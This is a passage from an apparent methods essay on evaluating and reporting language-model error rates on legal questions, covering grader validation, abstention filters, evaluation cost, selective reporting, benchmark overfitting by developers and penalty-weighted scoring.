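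| "A wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1" | 68.2 | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| "Cite only cases you are sure exist" | 66.9 | 5.6 | 27.5 |
| "Be brief" | 70.3 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| "Give me your best guess" | 74.3 | 19.6 | 6.1 |

To measure the model grader's errors, two lawyers checked 200 wrong answers and 400 right ones. The grader had caught 180 of the wrong answers (90%) and falsely flagged eight of the right ones (2%). It had originally marked 8.6% of all questions as answered wrongly, and correcting for its errors lowers that to 8.0%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone gives a range of 6.4% to 8.8%.

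A lawyer can use these tables to choose different settings for different tasks. With the filter at 50% coverage, Model M gives 1.5 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 8.0, but also 22.9 fewer right ones. She would do better without the filter when taking a first look at a problem. For a court filing, she might count one wrong answer as heavily as nine right ones, and the filter then raises the score from about −1 to 35. The tables also show that she shouldn't ask the model for short answers.

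The developer learns that better search could prevent up to 78 of the 160 errors, but 34 would remain even if the model had the right document. Preventing those 34 would take a model that reads more accurately.

### Cost, selective reporting and the wish for one number

Model M's report would require about 20,000 answers. A large developer could afford to generate them, but checking them by hand would be expensive. If the two lawyers each spent ten minutes on each of the 600 answers used to test the grader, they would need 200 hours in total. Farrow and colleagues used only 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 questions because of the expense. An evaluator with little money should test fewer instructions and preventive measures but keep the counts by condition and the test of the grader, because the other figures mean little without the grader's error rates.

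A longer report also gives a developer more results to choose from. The developer could advertise the 4% error rate on well-known points and put the rate on obscure ones in an appendix. One safeguard is to publish the list of conditions before testing and then report the results for all of them. Burnell and colleagues' call for question-by-question results would also encourage this. Outsiders should repeat at least part of the test, because honest developers make mistakes too. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

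Developers may also train or select models to do well on a particular test. Norman and colleagues recall a team that claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on a 2015 benchmark after submitting 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. The best of many attempts will look good even without real improvement. If 200 equally good models had scores that varied independently with a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 2.7 points too high on average.

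Norman and colleagues would reduce this temptation by giving developers tests to run privately before they submit. But developers can train on public questions, so Jackson and colleagues keep most of theirs secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the grading code and a sample of questions, keep the current set private, and release it once a new set replaces it. Experts outside the company could inspect the private questions in the meantime.

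For readers who will look at only one number, the evaluator can put a single score above the detailed tables, as AA-Omniscience does. For Model M, this line might read "47 points per 100 questions, if each error loses 3 points and 30% of questions concern obscure law".

A report must give the penalty beside the score because the penalty can change the result greatly. The same answers earn Model M 63 points with a penalty of 1 and −1 with a penalty of 9. A developer choosing the penalty after seeing the results would probably pick one that suited its model. An independent body should therefore set the penalty in advance or require scores at several penalties, which would add only one line to the report.
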